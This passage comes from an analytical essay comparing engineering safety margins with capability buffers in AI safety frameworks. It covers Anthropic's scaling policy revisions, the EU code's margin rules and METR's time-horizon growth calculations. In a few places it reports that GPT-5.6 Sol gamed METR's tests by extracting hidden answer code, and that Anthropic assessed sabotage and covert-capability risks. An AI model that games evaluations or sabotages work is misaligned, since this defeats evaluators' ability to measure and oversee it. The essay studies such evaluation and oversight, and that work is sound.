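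The limits themselves have turned out to be less conservative than they seemed. Experiments revealed new ways for cladding to become brittle. For example, cladding absorbs hydrogen during years of normal use, so it can become brittle with less than 17% oxidation. The NRC then proposed new criteria in *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014), but the 17% limit was still in the regulations in July 2026. Mark Leyse petitioned the NRC to change the rules, citing experiments on bundles of fuel rods. The NRC denied the petitions in *Calculated Maximum Fuel Element Cladding Temperature*.

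Some of the recaptured conservatism was therefore unnecessary, and some protected against errors that nobody had yet found. Engineers can tell which is which where they have measured the relevant quantity, as they have for decay heat and, through the steel samples, for reactor vessels. They are partly guessing where the original allowance had no recorded purpose.

### The rules in 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and speed up licensing. On 1 July 2026 the agency proposed a 553-page rule covering 17 areas. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said in the NRC's announcement (2026) that the rule "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism".

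*A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes two changes to 50.59. Owners could use calculated risks to show that a change has no more than a minimal effect, and they could change some methods of analysis without approval if they followed an accepted programme for checking models and their uncertainties. According to POWER, owners would still have to consider safety margins and backup protection, and the calculated risks would supplement the existing analysis instead of replacing it.

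Risk calculations would help owners avoid spending time on trivial changes, but they would probably have rated a new load on the Quad Cities dryer as unimportant because the dryer had no safety function.

The proposal would also let applicants suggest alternatives to fixed numerical limits, such as those on temperature and pressure, and would extend licence renewals from 20 years to 40. Nieh said this could eventually allow 100 years of operation, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*. The NRC argues that owners are finding and fixing ageing problems in good time. That is good evidence about the decades plants have already operated, but each renewal would depend on forecasts reaching twice as far ahead, so the surveillance samples and inspections between renewals would matter more.

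A second proposal, in September, would change the rules on earthquake design and defect reporting. Nieh said it "maintains strong safety margins while eliminating unnecessary constraints" (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026). In October the NRC finalised its first major change to reactor rules under the order. The change lets applicants use test data from government demonstration reactors. They must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026).

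Independent review is also changing. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, examined the reduction of the 2% allowance in 2000. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) describes a November rule that focuses the committee on novel designs and significant safety issues. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the rule, which is open for public comment until 17 December. Gayed (2026), in *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, an investment newsletter, says it ends mandatory committee review for 85 licence renewals. Renewals take plants to ages that no reactor has yet reached, though they may look routine beside a new type of reactor.

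The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) wrote to Nieh in September and questioned whether the NRC had adequately assessed the combined effect of 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents on safety. The committee was particularly concerned about the radiation protection proposal. It asked the NRC to list every requirement it was changing or removing and to justify each change. The NRC expected to publish the final version of the July rule in December 2026, according to Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A*.

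## Capability buffers in AI safety policies and regulation

The first numerical buffer for AI models is better documented than the 2% allowance on reactor power, since American regulators could not find out what that allowance had originally covered. Anthropic (2023) published the buffer's size and purpose, and a year later the company explained why it was dropping the number.

### A sixfold buffer

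The buffer was part of the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the models of the day. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it passed half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs that it could replicate itself. Anthropic committed to pausing training if a model was about to become too capable for the security protecting it from theft.

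A model also counted as level 3 if post-training work costing less than 1% of its training cost could make it dangerous. If a model cost $100 million to train, evaluators had to allow for what up to $1 million of fine-tuning, tools and better prompts might add. Anthropic expected that a thief could remove a model's trained refusals for less than that, so a refusal to help was not evidence of safety. The rule covered only the best techniques known at the time, and Anthropic acknowledged that it was hard to estimate how much later ones would add.

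Anthropic measured the buffer in effective compute, roughly the computation it would have taken to train a model without improvements in technique. A model trained with 10 units of computation, using methods twice as efficient as the old ones, has an effective compute of 20. The company planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It aimed for a sixfold buffer between the level that triggered a test and the level it considered dangerous.

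Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units, so the tests are set to trigger at 100. In the worst case, the model passes a test at just under 100 and continues training until the next test, at just under 400. It fails that test, and training stops a factor of 600/400 = 1.5 below the danger level. Spacecraft engineers would call the fourfold interval between tests a growth allowance and the remaining factor of 1.5 the margin.

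The match with the aircraft factor is a coincidence. This 1.5 margin had to cover both training that could continue during evaluation and tests that might understate what the model could do. If weak elicitation made a model appear to have half its real effective compute, the model could pass at just under 200 and reach nearly 800 before the next test, unless a three-monthly test came first. The margin could absorb a 1.5-fold error, but that would leave no room for anything else.

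Anthropic also decided in advance what to do if a model triggered a test. If the safeguards for the next level were not ready, it would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If so, the company could write a new test, but it had to update the policy before training resumed. If the model had already passed the dangerous level, Anthropic would lock down access to it and consider deleting it. If a model already on sale turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown, the company would stop offering it to new customers. Anthropic expected the buffer to make a full withdrawal unnecessary in most cases.

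### Why Anthropic gave up the number

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step. More seriously, it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It could not confidently predict a buffer with the techniques it had, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew.

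The revised policy dropped the sixfold buffer and the 1% rule. Evaluators now had to match the effort they expected from attackers and make an informal estimate of how much a model's scores would rise with further training and research. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company made this change because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to set a precise buffer size. Anthropic also lengthened the testing interval from three months to six because testing so often had left its teams too little time to improve the tests.

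The admission was honest, and stating a number nobody can measure gives false comfort. But the uncertainty that made the buffer hard to measure is also a reason to want a large one, and without a number, outsiders cannot tell whether the buffer is shrinking.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had no fixed buffer. It required a full reassessment of a model if effective compute had risen fourfold since the last one, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. The second trigger used calendar time because Anthropic had no way to measure how much those improvements added. Evaluators also had to include headroom in case somebody stole the model, or altered it through Anthropic's fine-tuning service, in the months after testing. The 2023 policy had combined the same fourfold interval with a sixfold buffer, so anyone could calculate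 that a margin of 1.5 times would remain at the next test.

The policy did have two other protections. Anthropic would treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. This put the burden of proof on those who wanted to proceed, as the Shuttle's flight reviews had done before the night of the Challenger teleconference. The official in charge of the policy could also allow less than a fourfold increase before the next assessment if a model was only just below a threshold.

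The policy also included an early marker for AI systems that could automate AI research. As long as a model could not perform a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, Anthropic would consider the research thresholds out of reach. Reactors similarly shut down automatically well below their safety limit. Once a model passes such a marker, evaluators have to test for the threshold itself, which is harder. By February 2026, Anthropic reported that it was getting harder to rule out the first research threshold with confidence. It still determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, based partly on assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". As a precaution, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

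### Arguments in place of fixed levels

Anthropic rewrote the policy that month, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) no longer specifies the safeguards for future models in advance. Under the new version, a developer whose models reach a threshold should instead make a strong argument that those models will not cause a catastrophe. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, keeps this structure.

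| | 2023 (version 1.0) | 2025 (version 2.2) | 2026 (version 3.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer | Sixfold in effective compute | "Sufficiently far" below the threshold | No general rule |
| Reassessment | Every fourfold increase or three months | Every fourfold increase or six months | A risk report every three to six months, and an extra analysis for a significantly more capable model |
| Allowance for post-training | Work costing under 1% of training | What a realistic attacker could do, plus headroom | No fixed method |
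| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training | Use interim measures, or withdraw the model and pause training | Weigh risks against benefits; firm commitments to delay depend on competitors |

Anthropic gave two reasons for the rewrite. It had found fixed lists of controls too rigid, because nobody could yet specify which controls future models would need. It also described a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would determine the pace of development and the world might be less safe. Anthropic therefore separated what it plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not commit to following the industry recommendations if other companies do not.

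Anthropic does commit to delaying development in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead in highly capable models and cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained. The second is when all the relevant competitors can make such an argument and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* confirms that the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing if safeguards were not ready. A personal post by an Anthropic employee, *responsible scaling policy v3*, replies that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The 2023 text supports this only in part, since Anthropic reserved the right to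 loosen its rules in "a situation of extreme emergency", such as a rogue state's reckless development of AI. Ordinary commercial competition is much more likely, so people had good reason to think the commitment was firmer than it was.

The collective action argument is serious, but it concerns whether a company can maintain a margin when its competitors do not. It does not affect how large the margin needs to be, just as one company overloading its bridge does not change the load on other companies' bridges.

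Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives an example of the new arguments. It uses eight claims to argue that Anthropic's models will not cause a catastrophe by pursuing their own goals. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report also lists what could undermine the argument, including capabilities changing suddenly with scale. In 2024, Anthropic had relied on capabilities improving smoothly when it judged that it could manage without a measured buffer.

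### A threshold met by forecast

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. One way to meet it is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" two years' progress in one year, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, the threshold is 81-fold growth (9 × 9) in a year.

In August, Anthropic estimated that the acceleration was below a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thinks they may plausibly have crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports METR's calculation that figures in the unredacted report implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers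 at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed.

The engineers' formula gives a margin of 2/1.97 − 1, or about 1.5%, for a measured factor of 1.97 against a limit of 2. In the ninefold example, a factor of 1.97 rather than 2 means 76-fold rather than 81-fold growth in a year. Boeing could distinguish 1.48 from 1.5 times limit load because it could load a complete airframe until it broke. Nobody can measure the pace of AI research that finely, so for practical purposes Anthropic had no buffer left.

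On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. It did not think the newly released Claude Mythos 5.2 had met the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that forecasts matter because benchmark results lag behind the research that produced them. Anthropic had admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards.

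Acting on a forecast is better than waiting for a test to fail, but outsiders cannot check this forecast. The filing does not specify which models Anthropic has in mind or how much acceleration it expects. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

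The consequences of crossing the threshold have also changed. Version 2.2 required that a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress have at least enough security to stop a state from stealing it. Version 3.4 recommends similar security for the whole industry. Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep logs of all critical AI development, use AI to search those logs for threats, and publish its findings for outside review.

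Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company went further on 30 November and paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. So a flexible policy does not rule out restraint. But a pause on release limits what customers can do with a model, whereas the 2023 commitment would have stopped training, and a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses.

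### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also began with numerical intervals for evaluations. OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. A sixfold interval would have used up all of Anthropic's buffer, so Google DeepMind would have needed a larger one. Both companies had dropped these intervals by 2025.

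OpenAI's 2025 framework has two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. OpenAI set no standard margin below either threshold. In July 2025, it treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that the system had reached that level. Treating uncertain cases as High works as a buffer, but its size depends on how uncertain the evaluators are.

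Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses an alert threshold set low enough to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests. If progress speeds up, the company can test more often or lower the threshold. This sensibly ties the buffer to the rate of progress, but Google DeepMind has not published the buffer's size.

### The safety margin in the EU Code

The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models goes further than the companies' own policies in listing what a margin must cover. Under Measure 4.1 of its safety and security chapter, a company defines tiers of risk, normally by what a model can do, and decides whether each risk is acceptable after including a safety margin. The margin has to allow for three kinds of uncertainty, which correspond fairly well to familiar engineering problems:

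| What the margin must allow for | Engineering equivalent | Anthropic's 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gains after the assessment | Growth in the load | Fourfold test interval inside a sixfold buffer |
| Tests that fail to draw out a model's full ability | A load estimate that is too low | Post-training work costing up to 1% of training |
| Safeguards that people bypass or disable | Strength below the design value | No number; attacks by expert testers |

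The code requires the margin to be appropriate to the risk but doesn't specify its size. Companies may use one overall margin or a separate one for each uncertainty. Separate margins would be more informative. For example, if a company expects a fourfold increase in effective compute before its next assessment, and thinks its tests may understate the model's capabilities by the equivalent of another twofold increase, it needs an eightfold buffer to cover both. If it reported only a single sixfold buffer, readers couldn't tell that the buffer was too small.

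Measure 7.2 requires each company to explain in a report to the EU's AI Office why it considers a model's risks acceptable, with details of the margin, and to list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The list resembles the limit of validity for aircraft, except that it describes conditions instead of setting a number of flights. Under Measure 7.6, the company must update the report if it has reason to think the justification no longer holds, for instance because of further post-training, new tools or more computation per answer. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

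These are good rules for a load that grows after approval, but the public cannot see how companies apply them. Companies send the reports to the AI Office and have to publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce the risk. The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026, but by early December it had published no decision on whether a particular margin was large enough. Until it does, what counts as an "appropriate" margin depends on what each company can persuade the AI Office to accept.

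### Proposals for sizing a margin

The 2024 paper on risk thresholds by Koessler and colleagues suggests working backwards from an acceptable level of risk. A developer or regulator would first decide how likely a given harm may be, then use that figure to help set the capability threshold. Suppose a government accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that somebody uses a model to carry out a mass-casualty attack. Analysts expect ten groups a year to try, and they expect safeguards to stop 99% of them from getting help. If a group without help always fails, then:

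10 × 0.01 × chance of success with the model's help = 1/10,000

The model should therefore give a group no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. If there might be five times as many groups, and the safeguards might stop only 98%, the limit falls to 1 in 10,000. The margin is a factor of ten, and anyone who disagrees can see which assumption to challenge.

The result is hard to check. By the same reasoning as the nuclear engineers' 59 runs, evaluators would need about 30,000 attempts without a success to be 95% confident that the chance of success is below 1 in 10,000. Koessler and colleagues accept that risk estimates are too unreliable to decide such cases directly, and they recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds. In their 2025 recommendations on intolerable risks, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, similarly advised setting thresholds that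 are "good, not perfect" and leaving a margin for what evaluators cannot yet measure. The Air Corps arrived at 1.5 in roughly this way, though it had years of flight records to learn from.

Other proposals would restrain capability growth itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), proposes five principles for American legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human control.

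In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits on how far developers may train models before they get better at understanding and monitoring them. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as expecting "further transformative capabilities" when the logarithm of perplexity falls to between about 0.68 and 0.7. Perplexity could give capability buffers a common scale for both the model and the limit, which they have lacked.

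Davidmanheim objects to the scale, saying that companies divide text into pieces of different sizes and that Anthropic's models use more pieces per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 words equally well, with a total error of 910. If one divides the text into 1,300 pieces and the other into 1,625, their errors per piece are 0.70 and 0.56, and the second appears to be far past the limit. Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead would remove the difference, provided everyone used the same text.

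In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the proposal and publishes the company's figures, but explains a larger problem. Perplexity reflects only the first stage of training, and not the later reinforcement learning that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore be at very different distances from a dangerous capability, and a developer could keep improving a model without moving any closer to the common limit.

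## How long a fixed buffer lasts when capabilities grow

Anthropic's first policy combined a sixfold buffer with regular tests because its models kept improving between one test and the next. How long a fixed buffer lasts depends on its size and on the rate of growth. If a measure of capability doubles every D days, and the dangerous level is k times the present one, then:

duration of the buffer = D × log₂(k)

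The best-known growth figures come from METR, the evaluator that reviewed Anthropic's risk report. METR tests AI models on software tasks and measures or estimates how long each task takes a human expert. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the model has a 50% success rate. In January 2026, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days among leading models released since 2023, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a November doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days.

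| Trend | Doubling time | Factor of 1.5 lasts | Factor of 4 lasts | Factor of 6 lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 115 days | 392 days | 507 days |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 77 days | 262 days | 339 days |
| November 2026 update | 110 days | 64 days | 220 days | 284 days |
| Since 2024, as estimated in January 2026 | 89 days | 52 days | 178 days | 230 days |

The last two rows come from different sets of tasks, so they are not good evidence that progress has slowed.

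A buffer's duration grows much more slowly than its size. Squaring the buffer, from a factor of 6 to 36, only doubles how long it lasts. If capabilities double every 131 days, a buffer would need to be a factor of almost 16,000 to last five years.

The buffer and the growth rate must also be in the same unit. Anthropic set its buffer in effective compute, not task length. If effective compute grows ninefold in a year, it doubles every 115 days and a sixfold buffer lasts 298 days.

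### New models and improved old ones

METR's trend compares successive models, so a developer can use it to estimate when a future model will reach a threshold. But a model already on sale improves only through post-training enhancements.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measures such improvements by their compute-equivalent gain, an estimate of how many times more training computation an ordinary model would need to match the enhanced model's score. In one case, training a checking model on every step of a solution, not just the final answer, raised a maths score by 8 percentage points. About 200 times more training computation had raised the score by 20 points, so the gain was roughly 200^(8/20), or 8.

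| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost, as a share of training | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Teaching it to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts and maths | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Choosing the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200 times |
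| An agent that explores many possible actions | Over 10 on programming | None | About 80 times |

Most of the enhancements Davidson and colleagues studied had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as training. A single cheap technique could therefore use up a sixfold buffer in the subject it helped with. They suggested a "safety buffer" for this reason.

Their figures are a poor guide to what a model released today might still gain. They compared enhanced models with fairly plain ones, whereas developers now build step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models before release. The gains were also mostly confined to particular subjects. The method can give absurd results, such as a gain of 1.2 million for one mathematics model, and Davidson and colleagues acknowledged that some such estimates seemed implausibly high.

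Recent measurements on a single model are scarce. When METR changed its testing software, it ran five models on the same tasks with the old and new versions. GPT-4o's time horizon was 9.2 minutes with one and 6.0 with the other, a factor of 1.5, while Claude Opus 4.5's differed by only 7%. On a larger set of tasks, each of the three models tested, including GPT-4o, had nearly the same horizon with both versions. METR was replacing its software, though, not trying to find the most that extra effort could add.

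A comparison for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra suggests that computation per answer can matter far more. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's horizon at around 30 minutes when it has to answer without writing out its reasoning. With reasoning and tools, according to Faisal, it can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, those tasks are 80 times as long. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different, but an evaluator who restricted a model's reasoning could badly underestimate what it can do.

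Retrying also helps, within limits. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on a third and sometimes succeeded on the rest. A user who could recognise a correct answer and retry indefinitely might therefore raise GPT-5's success rate on these tasks from about a half to two-thirds.

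These improvements arrive in steps, and nobody has measured a steady doubling time for them. The buffer for a released model should therefore cover the largest improvement somebody might plausibly find before the next review. METR's trend is the better guide for its successors.

### Adding measurement error

The buffer also has to cover measurement error. For new models on a steady trend, it should be at least:

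growth until the next review × error factor

The error factor here is the top of the confidence interval divided by the estimate. If capability doubles every 131 days, it grows by a factor of 2.6 in six months and 1.6 in three.

METR's January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, Ajeya Cotra's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) gives about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

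| Model | Error factor | Buffer for a six-month review | Buffer for a three-month review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.0 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.5 | 14 | 8.9 |

A sixfold buffer would have been just enough for Opus 4.5 and far too small for its successor, Opus 4.6, less than three months later. Opus 4.6 was close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure, so its interval was much wider.

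Improving tests can shrink the required buffer more than testing more often. When METR revised its suite, it increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, and the error factor for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3. This reduced the buffer needed between six-monthly reviews from 11.5 to 6.0. To achieve the same reduction with the old suite, a developer would have had to review its models every 58 days.

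The confidence intervals leave out some errors. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the others. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, although the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. Such an error matters if the threshold refers to real work, but not if the threshold is a score on the same test, because the error then shifts the model's result and the threshold equally.

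Cheating is harder to allow for. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited faults in the test, for instance by extracting hidden code that described the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do, but the model may be able to solve those tasks honestly, so counting them as failures could underestimate it.

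### When growth is not steady

A sudden jump in capability shortens a buffer by the number of months it puts a model ahead of trend. The research group Epoch AI concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. A jump that size would leave 126 of the 339 days in a sixfold buffer and 49 of the 262 days in a fourfold one.

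The trend can also speed up. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic advanced about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the interval for that estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If a doubling time of 131 days shortened in the same proportion, a sixfold buffer would last 169 days, with a range of 113 to 260 days.

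This calculation mixes two measures, since the speed-up is measured on Anthropic's internal capability index and the 131 days is based on task length. METR's public figures show a smaller change, but they cover only released models. A developer should therefore use growth figures from its own newest models where it can.

Gradual acceleration matters less over a single buffer. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the sixfold buffer would still last 311 days. The greater danger is continuing to use an old doubling time after several years of acceleration. Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound quickly, but also points out that researchers use up the easier improvements sooner, so AI has to help them more and more just to maintain the faster pace.

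Forecasts have often been too low. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the next month, and Cotra raised the forecast to over 100 hours. The November result of one working week, taken as 40 hours, was well above the January median but well below the revised forecast. A developer who had planned for 24 hours would have faced a horizon 1.7 times as long and lost about 97 days of buffer.

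Benjamin Todd's review of AI forecasts, *AI wasn't overhyped* (October 2026), found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. Todd had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. Sizing the buffer for a fast case is a sensible precaution. With a doubling time of 89 days, growth over six months is a factor of 4.1 instead of 2.6.

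### When the yardstick stops working

A buffer can't be calculated reliably if the test is too easy. When METR added Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks. If a developer had set a threshold at 100 hours, a result of "at least 16 hours" would mean that the buffer was at most a factor of 6.25 and that there might be no buffer.

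METR has since added much longer tasks, but another problem is that a model's horizon may understate what it can do on long projects. Cotra points out that people can often split a year-long software project into pieces that take a few weeks. A model with an 80-hour horizon appears to be a factor of 25 below a 2,000-hour project, but it might already be able to do much of the project if it could divide the work and coordinate copies of itself. Cotra doubts that this would work completely, because people on a large project benefit from understanding the whole.

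Equal ratios do not always represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Difficulty rose more steadily with length among longer tasks, which is reassuring for current models as far as the data reach.

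Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI capability has units of equal size. For example, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 162. These scores don't mean that Astra is 2.5% more capable, so a buffer on this index has to be a number of points rather than a percentage. If scores rose by 15 points a year, a 10-point buffer would last eight months.

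Lewis's objection is a good reason to distrust claims that a model is "six times" below a threshold. It applies less to estimates of how long the buffer will last, because changing the scale does not change the date on which a given trend crosses the threshold. The scale still matters when a developer has to extend the trend, because growth that looks steady on one scale can seem to accelerate on another.

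Training computation has well-defined units, but it is a poor proxy for capability. Kaplan explains in a December 2026 article that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that were the most capable of their time, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Under a limit on raw computation, the buffer could therefore appear unchanged while models became much more capable. Effective compute avoids this problem only to the extent that the developer can measure how much algorithms have improved.

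Horizons also differ widely between fields. METR (2026) found that they were similar for mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight.

Some important abilities have no numerical scale. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, includes tasks that depend on judgement. In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers assessed. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful, although the best recent models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. That change is evidence of progress, but nobody can calculate a doubling time from it.

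## Which engineering practices carry over to AI and which break down

AI developers should find it easier to borrow engineers' rules about who decides and who checks than methods that depend on measurements nobody has yet made. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, provide some evidence for this. They scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They also worked out what a company would score if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve had on each criterion:

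| Part of the policy | Median company | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Measuring risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |

Stelling and colleagues suggest that good governance practices already exist but most companies have not adopted them, while some methods for measuring AI risk may still have to be invented. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may behave better or worse than its score.

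### Allowances, expiry dates and changes

Spacecraft engineers add 25% to a rough estimate of a metal structure's mass, but only 0.1% once they have built and weighed several. They can do this because they have records of how much mass earlier designs gained. To set AI margins the same way, developers would have to retest each released model after, say, a year, using the best tools and prompts then available, and publish how much its results had improved. By the formula behind the nuclear engineers' 59 runs, there would be 95% confidence that the largest gain among 29 such models would cover at least 90% of later models' gains, provided that later models improved in the same way.

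Nobody appears to have published such a record by 2026. Stelling and colleagues found little or nothing in seven of the twelve policies about how fine-tuning and tools could make a model more capable. Microsoft's policy is an exception and commits the company to re-evaluating models for such gains at least every six months. A spacecraft's allowance can shrink as its design settles, but an AI allowance would have to go back up if a new kind of tool made an old model more capable.

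Airlines must stop flying an airliner when it reaches its limit of validity, even if inspectors have found nothing wrong with it. The nearest AI equivalents are Microsoft's re-evaluations and the six-monthly reports under the EU's code. These are weaker because they only set a date for a review. A developer that misses the date may be breaking a commitment, but the model stays on sale.

The FAA's rule limiting new aircraft to half the number of flights simulated so far may be a better precedent. A developer could limit an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself, to half the length of the longest unattended run that evaluators have studied. If that run lasted 40 hours, the agent could work unattended for 20 hours, and the limit could rise as evaluators studied longer runs.

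An expiry date is useful only if somebody can enforce it. A developer can switch off a model it runs on its own computers, but once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), anyone can keep a copy and nobody can recall the copies. Before publishing the weights, the developer would need to show that the model will stay safe for as long as copies exist, whatever improvements users might make.

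Developers also change their models too often to repeat a full review each time. Nuclear plant owners use 10 CFR 50.59 to decide which changes need approval. The EU's code provides part of this guidance for AI by naming developments that can require an updated report, but the company still has to judge whether a particular change is big enough to matter.

Small updates to an AI model can add up, as small changes can at nuclear plants. Suppose a developer requires a new review only when an update raises a test score by more than 5% over the previous version. Ten updates of 4% each would raise the score by 48% without a review. If the developer instead compared each update with the last fully reviewed version, the second update would trigger a new review.

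That rule failed at San Onofre because the owner did not foresee the vibration in its new steam generators. AI developers can rely less on foresight because they can run a standard set of tests before every change, including changes they expect to be harmless. Such testing is much cheaper for software than for a steam generator.

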